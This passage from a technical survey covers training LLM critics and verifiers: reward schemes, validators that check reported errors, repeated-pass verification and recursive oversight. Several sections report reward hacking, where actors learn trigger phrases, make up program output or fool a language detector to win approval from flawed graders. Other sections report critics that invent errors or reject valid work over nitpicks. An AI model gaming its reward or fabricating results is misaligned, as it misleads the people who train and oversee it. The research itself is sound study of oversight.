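$$w > \frac{b}{b+f}$$

If the actor fixes 15% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones, the critic should reject any answer with more than a 40% chance of being wrong. If the actor fixes only 1% and still breaks 10%, the cutoff rises to 91%, and the critic should approve nearly everything. If the actor never breaks a right answer, rejecting everything does no harm.

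The best verdict therefore depends on how the actor reacts as well as on whether the answer is right. A real actor adds more noise because it may correct a mistake that the critic approved or ignore a false complaint, and in both cases the critic earns full reward for a wrong verdict.

### Critique-RL's two rewards

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, observed this problem during training and combined the two rewards to fix it. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $v$ be the critic's verdict on the original answer, coded the same way, and let $y'$ be the rewrite. The two rewards are

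$$r_{\text{verdict}} = \mathbf{1}[v = s(y)], \qquad r_{\text{revision}} = s(y')$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The researchers began with revision rewards alone, using Qwen2.5-3B on school-level word problems. Besides $r_{\text{revision}}$, they tried two variants:

$$r_{\Delta} = s(y') - s(y), \qquad r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{wrong answer, right rewrite} \\ 0.2 & \text{right answer, right rewrite} \\ 0 & \text{wrong rewrite} \end{cases}$$

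With $r_{\text{revision}}$ or $r_{\Delta}$, the critic became too conservative. The actor broke fewer right answers, but it did not fix many more wrong ones. It makes sense that these two rewards had similar effects, since $s(y)$ is the same for every critique of a given answer and cancels when an algorithm compares those critiques.

With $r_{\text{correction}}$, the critic became too aggressive. The actor fixed more wrong answers but kept changing right answers to wrong ones. The simple model above predicts this because keeping a right answer is now worth only 0.2, which lowers the cutoff for rejecting an answer from 40% to 12% with the same actor.

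All three rewards improved the critic's verdicts on right answers or on wrong ones, while its verdicts on the other kind got worse. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first uses only $r_{\text{verdict}}$. The second uses

$$r_{\text{revision}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

along with a penalty for drifting away from the critic that the first stage produced. The aim is to teach the critic to judge, and then to teach it to give useful advice without losing its judgment.

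The researchers compared this method with supervised fine-tuning and with their own version of CTRL on three mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-3B was both actor and critic. "Verdicts" is the percentage of original answers that the critic judged correctly, and "answers" is the percentage of final answers that were right. The first row assumes that the critic always gives whichever verdict is more often correct:

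| | MATH verdicts | MATH answers | GSM8K verdicts | GSM8K answers | AQuA verdicts | AQuA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant verdict, no rewrite | 63.1 | 36.9 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.5 | 44.2 | 76.3 | 69.1 | 62.0 | 46.5 |
| CTRL | 69.3 | 46.1 | 76.7 | 70.6 | 62.2 | 53.5 |
| Critique-RL | 82.8 | 48.6 | 87.4 | 75.9 | 69.9 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the critics trained without a verdict reward were only 3 to 6 points better than a critic that rejected every answer. Critique-RL was almost 20 points better with an unweighted verdict reward, so a class imbalance of about two to one does not always lead a critic to give the more common verdict every time.

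Critique-RL's verdicts on MATH were 13.5 points more accurate than CTRL's, but the actor's final answers were only 2.5 points more accurate. The actor may still fail to correct an answer after the critic judges it wrong.

To measure the quality of the advice separately, the researchers used an answer key at test time to tell the system which answers were wrong, so the critic only had to help fix them. Critique-RL's final accuracy on MATH rose from 48.6% to 53.3%, compared with 50.2% for CTRL with the key, so its advice was better as well as its verdicts. The rise also shows that Critique-RL's remaining verdict errors had lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points. The 48.6% figure is the relevant one for deployment, where there is no answer key.

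It is less clear that the order of the stages matters much. A critic that skipped the first stage and trained on the combined reward from the start still judged 79.7% of MATH answers correctly and brought final accuracy to 47.6%, so most of the gain over CTRL seems to come from including a verdict reward at all. The full method may also have benefited from longer training, since each stage lasted 500 steps. A second pass through both stages raised verdict accuracy to 86.5% and final answer accuracy to 51.0%.

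A newer study gives more support to the staged order. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained one model to write web pages, criticize them and revise them. The critic reads the code and predicts which of the page's requirements it meets, without running it. Its verdict reward balances the classes within each critique:

$$D = a_{\text{fail}} + a_{\text{pass}} - 1$$

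Here $a_{\text{fail}}$ and $a_{\text{pass}}$ are the shares of unmet and met requirements that the critic judges correctly. If a page has both met and unmet requirements, a critic that calls them all met or all unmet earns 0. GRPO also preserves this balance, because it depends on the judgments in each critique and not on a weight applied to the whole group.

The revision reward $H$ is the average score of three rewrites minus the score of the original page, which makes it less sensitive to one lucky rewrite. Training used $D$ alone for the first 15 updates and $H + 0.2D$ after that. The table shows the quality of the revised pages on two benchmarks:

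| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Revision only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdict first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Combining the rewards from the start was no better than using the verdict reward alone, while the staged version was best on both benchmarks. Since the same model wrote, criticized and revised the pages, some of the gain may come from better writing rather than better critiques. When Meng and colleagues trained the model to write and revise without a critic, it scored 40.0 on WebRise but only 26.7 on WebGen-Bench, so the critic's contribution varied a great deal between benchmarks.

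### Paying only for what the critic adds

A rewrite can succeed without the critic's help, and two recent methods try to avoid paying for such successes. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, compare the critic with the actors it reads. Three actors answer a mathematics problem, and the critic reads their answers and writes a new one. It is thus not a critic in the usual sense, since it gives no verdict. Its advantage is

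$$A = 2\,(s - \bar{s}) + \ell$$

where $s$ is 1 if the critic's answer is right and 0 if not, $\bar{s}$ is the share of actors that were right, and $\ell$ is a small adjustment that favors short answers. Ignoring $\ell$, a right answer has an advantage of 2 when every actor was wrong and 0 when every actor was right. A wrong answer has an advantage of 0 when every actor was wrong and −2 when every actor was right.

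The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2 in both cases, so this is not a real bonus for succeeding where the actors failed. Because the critic cannot change $\bar{s}$, subtracting it does not, on average, alter what the critic learns. It mainly affects how noisy the updates are. To put more weight on the problems the actors got wrong, the formula would have to multiply the reward by something that depends on $\bar{s}$.

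The results fit this analysis. Training with the whole system raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 39.9% to 41.9%, using three actors and three critics both before and after training. Replacing the special advantage with the standard GRPO one lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.095$). Pulici and colleagues also point out that their critics corrected the actors on 19.6% of questions, more than any other model they tested, but the best competitor did so on 19.3% and the untrained model on 18.5%.

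*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem more directly, using creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. In a preliminary test, larger critics wrote critiques that a model judge rated higher, but these critiques did not reliably lead to greater improvement by the same actor, the model that revises its work in response. Larger actors gained more from the same critiques. The researchers conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on the actor that has to act on it.

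A judge model assigns the reward, called TAIScore, on a scale from 1 to 10, based on the request, the original text, the critique and the rewrite. The score depends on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the critique and the rewrite stayed true to the request. A critique scores low if the text improved for some other reason, or if the advice was sound but beyond the actor's ability.

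The researchers tested several kinds of feedback with the same actor, Qwen3-8B, and the same original texts, which scored 72.33 on a writing benchmark:

| Feedback to the actor | Gain from rewriting |
|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A TAIScore critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| 8-billion critic, rewarded for critiques that look good | 1.90 |
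| 8-billion critic, rewarded for better rewrites | 2.11 |
| 8-billion critic, rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

Rewriting the text alone produced about a third of the best critic's gain. Experiments that compare rewrites guided by a critic with text that was not rewritten, as in the first rows of the CTRL and Critique-RL tables, can therefore overstate the value of the critique. A mismatched critique produced the smallest gain, which suggests that the content of the matched critiques mattered.

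Critics also worked better when they were trained with the actor that would use them. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each with a different actor, then used each critic's feedback to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B improved that model's writing by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. A developer who replaces the actor may therefore need to retrain the critic.

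The weak point of this method is the judge, since a critic can learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. The researchers had a model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore critiques for 200 prompts, and its top choice matched the original judge's for 89.5% of them. This agreement makes it less likely that the scores reflect one model's quirks, but two models can still share a bias.

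### What each reward pays for

The table below compares the main rewards for answers that have an answer key. Balancing the classes changes how much each kind of answer counts in training but doesn't change which verdict gets the higher reward. TAIScore has no fixed values, but it should be low in the last row, where the actor fixes the answer despite a bad critique. The other rewards give full credit in that row, and only a check on the reported error itself would prevent that.

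| Answer | Critic's output and actor's response | Verdict reward | Revision reward | Critique-RL, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approves, and the answer stays | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Right | Rejects, but the actor keeps the answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Rejects, and the actor breaks the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Approves, and the answer stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Names the real error, and the actor fixes it | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
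| Wrong | Names the real error, but the actor can't fix it | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Invents an error, but the actor finds the right answer | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

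## Checking that the errors a critic reports are real

A reward based only on the verdict gives a critic full credit for rejecting a flawed proof, even if the critic invented the flaw it describes. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral exams, and experts marked any errors. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when its explanations also had to match the experts'. The average drop across 11 models was 12.3 points. Weak explanations earned partial credit, so these drops don't directly give the share of bad critiques.

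### Grading the critique as well as the verdict

The Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with this problem by adding a second model that checks whether the errors the critic reports are real. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with 17,503 competition problems that require a proof. A model wrote the proofs, and experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.

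The critic read a proof without a reference solution, listed any problems it found and predicted the score. If $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ is the critic's, its reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

multiplied by a format term, which is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

To reward accurate explanations as well, the researchers had experts grade a set of the critic's analyses and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those grades. It checks whether the reported defects exist and whether they justify the score. An analysis gets 1 if everything in it holds up, 0.5 if some of the reported defects are false, and 0 if all of them are. This grade then multiplies the critic's reward:

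$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table works out the reward for some typical responses, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes:

| Critic's response | Proof that deserves 0 | Proof that deserves 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right score, only real errors | 1 | 1 |
| Right score, some errors invented | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right score, all errors invented | 0 | 0 |
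| No errors reported, score of 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions to accept any analysis that reports no defects, even if the proof has obvious ones. The meta-verifier thus penalizes invented errors, and only $R_{\text{score}}$ can penalize missed ones. A critic that suspects a minor gap but can't locate it gets a higher reward for approving the proof than for guessing where the gap is, which leads to some false approvals.

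Adding the meta-verifier's grade to the critic's reward raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs kept out of training, without making its predicted scores less accurate. However, the same meta-verifier measured this gain, so the critic may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly even if they are no more accurate. The starting average was probably below 0.85 among analyses that reported defects, because those that report none normally get full marks.

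In the last two rounds of training, the critic and the meta-verifier replaced the experts as a source of labels. The critic analyzed each new proof many times. For each analysis that reported a problem, the meta-verifier ran several checks, and the majority decided whether the analysis was valid. The lowest score that any analysis gave the proof became its label if enough valid analyses gave that score. If no analysis that reported a problem was valid, the label was 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

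Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure. If the critic misses a flaw every time, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next critic is trained to treat such proofs as correct.

### Separating the search from the check

DeepSeek's second model works mainly during training. OSVerify, the system that Nie and colleagues built for searches with few valid results, checks every complaint before it can lead to a rejection:

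1. A model splits the solution into two parts at a natural boundary and splits each part again, unless it is too short to divide. Together with the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. A *proposer* searches each piece for errors, with the full problem and solution in view. It quotes the passage, says what is wrong and explains how the error affects the result.
3. A validator reads one proposed error at a time and labels it "not real", "minor" or "substantial". It does this 16 times for each error.
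4. The share of "substantial" labels is the error's score. The system rejects the solution if its highest-scoring error reaches a threshold.

The proposer can report errors it only suspects because the validator filters its reports. The validator's instructions treat a wrongful rejection as worse than a missed error. Before accepting a counterexample, the validator must restate the exact claim being challenged and check that the counterexample meets all of the claim's conditions. If it can't confirm this, it must answer "not real".

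Whether a flaw is minor depends on the purpose of the proof, so the researchers wrote a separate standard for each test set. A validator needs a written standard to tell a nitpick from a serious omission. For contest problems, a missing argument that isn't routine is a substantial error. For research problems, where experts accept a concise outline, the same gap is minor unless there is a specific reason to think the argument fails.

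To test whether a named error is easier to judge than a whole solution, Nie and colleagues gave both tasks to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On solutions to research-level problems, its AUROC was 0.68 for judging whole solutions and 0.90 for judging proposed errors. The gap supports the idea behind the method, but the two tests used different items, and people labeled the 94 whole solutions while a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the proposed errors. The second test also leaves out every error the proposer missed.

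The full system has to find errors as well as confirm them. The table shows the share of wrong solutions the full system rejected when gpt-oss-120b filled both roles and the false rejection rate was at most 5%. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

| | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on whole solutions | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
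| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

OSVerify left experts an average of 46% fewer wrong solutions to review than voting did, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. Training the validator did not help on Hard2Verify, where the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors that the proposer raised.

The thresholds for these results also came from the test labels. In a more realistic trial on Putnam100, Nie and colleagues set the threshold on 100 valid solutions to other problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no solutions, because staying within the limit would have required more "wrong" votes than the 16 it had.

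This checking takes a lot of computing. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution, roughly half of them for validation. But voting would not have matched OSVerify even with the same amount of computing. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 solution, voting rejected 41.4% of the wrong solutions and OSVerify rejected 86.2%.

### Training the validator

To train the validator, the researchers needed examples of substantial complaints, which justify rejecting a solution, and of complaints that don't. Any error that the proposer reported in a valid solution was an example of the second kind. Complaints about wrong solutions were harder to label because the proposer may have missed the real flaw and invented another. The researchers therefore gave an untrained validator the reference answer and had it check each of these complaints five times. They labeled a complaint substantial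 if at least three checks confirmed it, and discarded the rest.

This produced 784 substantial errors and 903 that were minor or not real. The validator was not given reference answers during training with GRPO. It received a reward of 1 for a correct decision. If a complaint didn't justify rejection, either "minor" or "not real" counted as correct. When the researchers skipped the check on complaints about wrong solutions, the trained system rejected 84.8% of the wrong solutions on Putnam100, compared with 89.6% with the check. The difference was smaller on the other two test sets.

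With stronger models in both roles, Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main results still held after corrections. The researchers don't report how many other complaints the experts rejected, so the reviews show that OSVerify can find real errors in advanced work, but not how often it reports errors that aren't there.

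### When a false rejection is not false

A critic can reject a supposedly right answer because it invented an error, because it objected to a nitpick, or because the answer key is wrong. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reviewed such cases by hand. Their critics had rejected contest proofs that human graders had given full marks:

| Critic | Serious error that the graders missed | Minor flaw | Invented error |
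|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The weakest critic nearly always made things up, while the other three were more often right than the graders or at least had a point. The samples are small, and the researchers were judging their own method. But if the pattern is general, training a strong critic on labels like the graders' would penalize it for some of its best criticisms.

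Nie and colleagues found similar mistakes in Hard2Verify and changed five labels from valid to invalid. One of the relabeled solutions concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. Its argument depended on the claim that every dividing line must run all the way across. That claim is false for a square whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is two squares, because the line between the two squares stops halfway up. A critic would have been right to object to the claim, but under the original label the objection would have counted as a false rejection.

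Some strong critics reject correct work over nitpicks. GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs 95 times in the tests by Kong and colleagues, and in 94 of these cases it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models also reject correct code for breaking requirements that nobody stated, mishandling extreme inputs that the task doesn't cover, or making tiny rounding errors.

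Training needs to correct invented errors and nitpicks differently. A validator can refute an invented error by checking the answer, but a nitpick is a true statement about the answer, so a reward based only on whether the reported flaw exists would encourage nitpicking. DeepSeek's middle score of 0.5 and OSVerify's "minor" label both let the critic report a small flaw without treating it as fatal.

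### Passing the same check eight times

Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to critique proofs, using about 2,000 proofs annotated by experts. A grading model compared each critique with the experts' notes. A full match scored 1, a critique that found the main error but missed or added smaller ones scored 0.75, a right verdict with a poor explanation scored 0.5, and a wrong verdict scored 0. With the experts' notes, the grader can penalize missed errors as well as invented ones, but every training proof must be annotated. Its grades matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

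The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

| Version | Right proofs approved | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for verdict and explanation | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
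| With eight passes required | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the explanation improved detection of flawed proofs by about five points without reducing approvals of correct ones. The extra annotated proofs were mostly flawed, so they made the critic too quick to reject. To restore the balance, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections and added about 1,200 of these as correct examples.

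The final version of the critic did better than GPT-5.5, which approved 63.2% of the correct proofs and rejected 80.0% of the flawed ones. However, the critic's training included other proofs of problems from the same benchmark, and its instructions allow for a reference solution. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the critic would judge a proof of a new problem without a reference solution.

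The last row of the table uses the rule that Huang and colleagues call *pessimistic verification*, which accepts a proof only if every pass approves it. If each pass catches a flaw with probability $d$ and the passes are independent, then $k$ passes catch it with probability

$$1 - (1-d)^k$$

With $d = 0.3$ and eight passes, the chance that at least one pass finds the flaw is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. A majority vote would catch it only 6% of the time, because at least five of the eight passes would have to find the same hard-to-spot flaw. This explains why Huang and colleagues saw almost no benefit from majority voting but steady gains from the pessimistic rule.

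The same formula applies to false rejections. If each pass wrongly rejects 2% of correct proofs, at least one of eight independent passes will reject $1 - 0.98^8$, or about 15%, of them. DeepSeek's most intensive proof search stops early only when a proof passes 64 checks in a row. If those checks were independent and had the same 2% error rate, about 73% of correct proofs would fail at least one.

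### Why repeated passes are not independent

The results of Kong and colleagues differ sharply from these predictions because their critic mostly repeated its first verdict, which limited both the benefit and the harm of asking again. The critic rejected 77.0% of flawed proofs in a single pass and 85.0% in eight passes, while eight independent passes would have rejected practically all of them. It approved 81.4% of correct proofs in a single pass, and 79.4% survived all eight passes. Only about 19% would have survived if the passes had been independent.

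Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains the pattern with a simple model. Some flaws are easy for a given critic to spot and others are nearly invisible to it. The easy ones fail the first pass, so later passes face mostly the flaws that this critic tends to miss. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one pass approves a particular flawed answer. The share of flawed answers that survive $k$ passes is the average of $\alpha^k$ over all of them, which is larger than the average of $\alpha$ raised to the power $k$. If $\alpha$ follows a beta distribution with mean $\bar\alpha$, as in the earlier model of juries, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two passes on the same flawed answer, the share is

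$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{a+j}{a+b+j}, \qquad a+b = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1, \qquad a = \bar\alpha\,(a+b)$$

If each pass catches 30% of flaws and the correlation between passes is 0.3, eight passes catch about 73% of flaws, compared with 94% if the passes were independent. If verdicts on correct answers are equally correlated, eight passes raise a 2% false rejection rate to about 7.5%, compared with 15% if they were independent.

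Extra passes will not catch flaws that the critic can never detect, and they can make results worse. If most right answers are vulnerable to a false complaint and the critic almost always misses some flaws, further passes eventually remove right answers faster than wrong ones. Han tested the model on simulated verdicts, so it explains how correlation works but does not measure how strong the correlation is in real critics.

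Correlation doesn't always keep false rejections low enough, either. When Nie and colleagues rejected every solution that failed at least one of 16 whole-solution checks, false rejections exceeded even a 10% limit on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval with both models they tried.

Shared errors also limit panels of different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges on a classification task provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between different Gemini models (0.40). But adding five open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 on one benchmark.

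Changing how a critic searches may be more useful than repeating the search. Nie and colleagues describe a paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier version of the paper that had been missed by human reviewers and in 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro.

### Who checks the checker?

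A validator can also be wrong, so a developer might add another model to check it. This makes sense only if each level of checking is easier than the one below it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, using 32 university graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams.

Some participants answered a question. Others wrote critiques, in which they analyzed two of those answers and gave their own. At the next level, participants read two critiques along with the original answers and answered again. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 66.3% for first answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. It also rose at every level on the other four exams.

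But people at higher levels had more of other people's work to draw on. For a fairer comparison, Wen and colleagues took majority votes among answers or critiques that had required about the same total effort:

| Exam | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
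| Visual puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Each exam had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 points. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among ordinary critiques by less than three questions on every exam, and on two exams the methods were practically tied. Critiquing the critiques may help, but most of the improvement in this experiment came from having more people look at each question.

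The gains were uneven when people checked an AI's work on harder questions. Participants answered 43.8% of the mathematics questions correctly by themselves and 68.8% after reading answers by Qwen2.5-72B, which was right 63.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 70.3% when they read the model's critiques, but fell to 65.6% when they read its critiques of critiques.

Models gained little from checking one another. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time when shown one right answer and one wrong one, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Critiques of critiques were no better at recovering from two wrong inputs. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The task was also harder than a validator's, because each critic had to answer the question, not just decide whether a reported error was real.

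Even when reviewers only have to check a reported error, they can all be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in widely used software, in which some AI agents proposed flaws and others tried to refute them. Ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have helped attackers decrypt messages. Another agent then compiled and tested the library and found that the flaw did not exist. In a different program, the reviewers unanimously dismissed a reported flaw that turned out to be real and later received an official vulnerability number. Agarwal now requires a working test before reporting a security flaw, however many reviewers agree.

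## Training the actor on the critic's grades

A developer can also use a critic's verdicts as the actor's reward. Training shifts the actor toward answers that earn more reward, so if the critic wrongly approves some kind of answer, the actor tends to write more of that kind. A critic that wrongly approves few answers in a fixed test set can therefore wrongly approve many during training.

### What one wrong grade teaches

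Suppose an actor answers the van question eight times. Two answers correctly give 40 km/h. The other six give 45 km/h because they average the speeds, and one of these six ends with "I have double-checked this result." The table shows the GRPO advantage of each answer under three critics. The first critic makes no mistakes, the second approves any answer that contains the "double-checked" sentence, and the third rejects one of the correct answers because it is written as "40.0".

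| Answer | No mistakes | One false approval | One false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right answer | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Second right answer ("40.0") | +1.73 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, with the extra sentence | −0.58 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| Each of the other five wrong answers | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

Because of the false approval, the extra sentence earns as much reward as the right method. It is also easier to learn and works on every question. Once all eight answers contain it, they all earn the same reward and the actor stops learning, even if most of the answers are wrong.

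A false rejection usually only withholds reward. Here, it makes one right answer slightly less likely, but the other right answer gets a bigger boost and all the wrong answers still become less likely. If the critic always rejects "40.0", the actor can learn to write "40". If the critic rejects every right answer to some type of question, the actor learns nothing from those questions.

Random mistakes do less harm than the table might suggest. If the critic wrongly approves a share $e$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $m$ of right ones, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

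$$1 - m - e$$

If the critic gives 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and misjudges 20% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, correct answers score 0.6 higher on average instead of 1. The actor's training signal is weaker but still favors correct answers. This holds only if the actor cannot influence which answers the critic misjudges. If a critic approves only the 5% of wrong answers that contain a particular sentence, it will approve nearly all wrong answers once the actor learns to include that sentence.

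### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of such patterns by adding deliberate mistakes to a perfect grader. They used decimal arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, began with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% when trained on accurate grades.

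| Mistake added to the grader | Effect on the actor |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Approves wrong answers that are close enough | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

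A grader that rejected every right answer written in English slowed the training but did not stop it. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words so that the language detector misclassified its answers.

The two trigger words had different effects because each led the actor to solve problems in a different way. An actor rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct arithmetic. An actor rewarded for "python" wrote code it could not run and made up the output. In one example, it gave −33.054 for the problem above, whose answer is 79.637.

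Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would have under accurate grading. If $C(t)$ is negative, answers with the trigger are worse than average. Common triggers with negative $C(t)$ led to collapse, while those with positive $C(t)$ usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with negative $C(t)$ tended to disappear before they did any harm.

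The grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the grader approved, so that it accepted only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This grader made fewer false approvals at the start but produced a worse actor, probably because it pushed the actor to err consistently in one direction.

### Is a cheap critic good enough?

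Two papers from September 2026 seem to disagree about how much grading errors matter. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, report that training is robust to them. They screened 52 models as critics and chose 12 to grade answers to medical, legal and financial questions against rubrics. The actors were Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as reference judges to measure each critic's accuracy and to score the trained actors.

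On average, the critic Gemma 4 26B achieved 95% of the improvement that the best critic in each comparison achieved. Its grading cost 98.8% less than the reference judges' would have. Grading a sample of medical tasks cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks with Gemma, compared with $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6.

More accurate critics did not always produce better actors. GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the actor trained on its grades scored 0.37 on the medical questions, compared with 0.46 for the actor trained on Grok's. Plesner and colleagues also cite their earlier experiment on programming tasks, in which randomly flipping up to 20% of the rewards lowered performance by about one percentage point.

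The title is more sweeping than the results. The researchers chose Gemma 4 26B as the critic after seeing how well actors trained with it did, and they did not repeat runs to measure the effect of chance. Some critics also made actors worse. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 against the reference judges. The actor trained with Gemma was among the best, but training with Qwen3 8B left scores below those of an untrained model. The study doesn't explain why, but Qwen3 8B's errors may have been easier to exploit, especially for an actor that had started as the same model.

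*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) argues that average error rates hide the errors that matter most. The paper tests four programs that use fixed rules, not critic models, to compare a final math answer with an answer key. Xin rewrote 4,990 known answers in 43 ways and collected 307,420 verdicts from the programs. Some rewrites kept the answer's meaning, such as adding a period, and others changed it, such as adding 1.

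The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that kept the meaning. For one program, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejections. Based on Egashira and colleagues' results, an actor could learn to avoid such errors. More worryingly, another program accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was at least 10,000, but never when it was smaller, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, and 1 is 0.01% of 10,000. Its false approval rate on these tests averaged 16.0%, but the errors followed a rule that an actor could learn, rather than occurring at random.

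Xin trained no models and relies on Egashira and colleagues for the claim that systematic errors damage training. But even a systematic error does little harm if the actor gains nothing by exploiting it. In Egashira and colleagues' work, near misses could be off by 10% or even 100%, so an actor could earn the reward without calculating carefully. A tolerance of 0.01% saves the actor much less work.

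The two September papers are mostly compatible. Both find that a single accuracy figure poorly predicts how well a grader will work. Plesner and colleagues show that some inexpensive critics can train an actor well for about 100 updates despite their particular errors. They did not specifically test whether actors could exploit those errors over a longer run. They also used language models to score the trained actors, and those models may share the critics' weaknesses.

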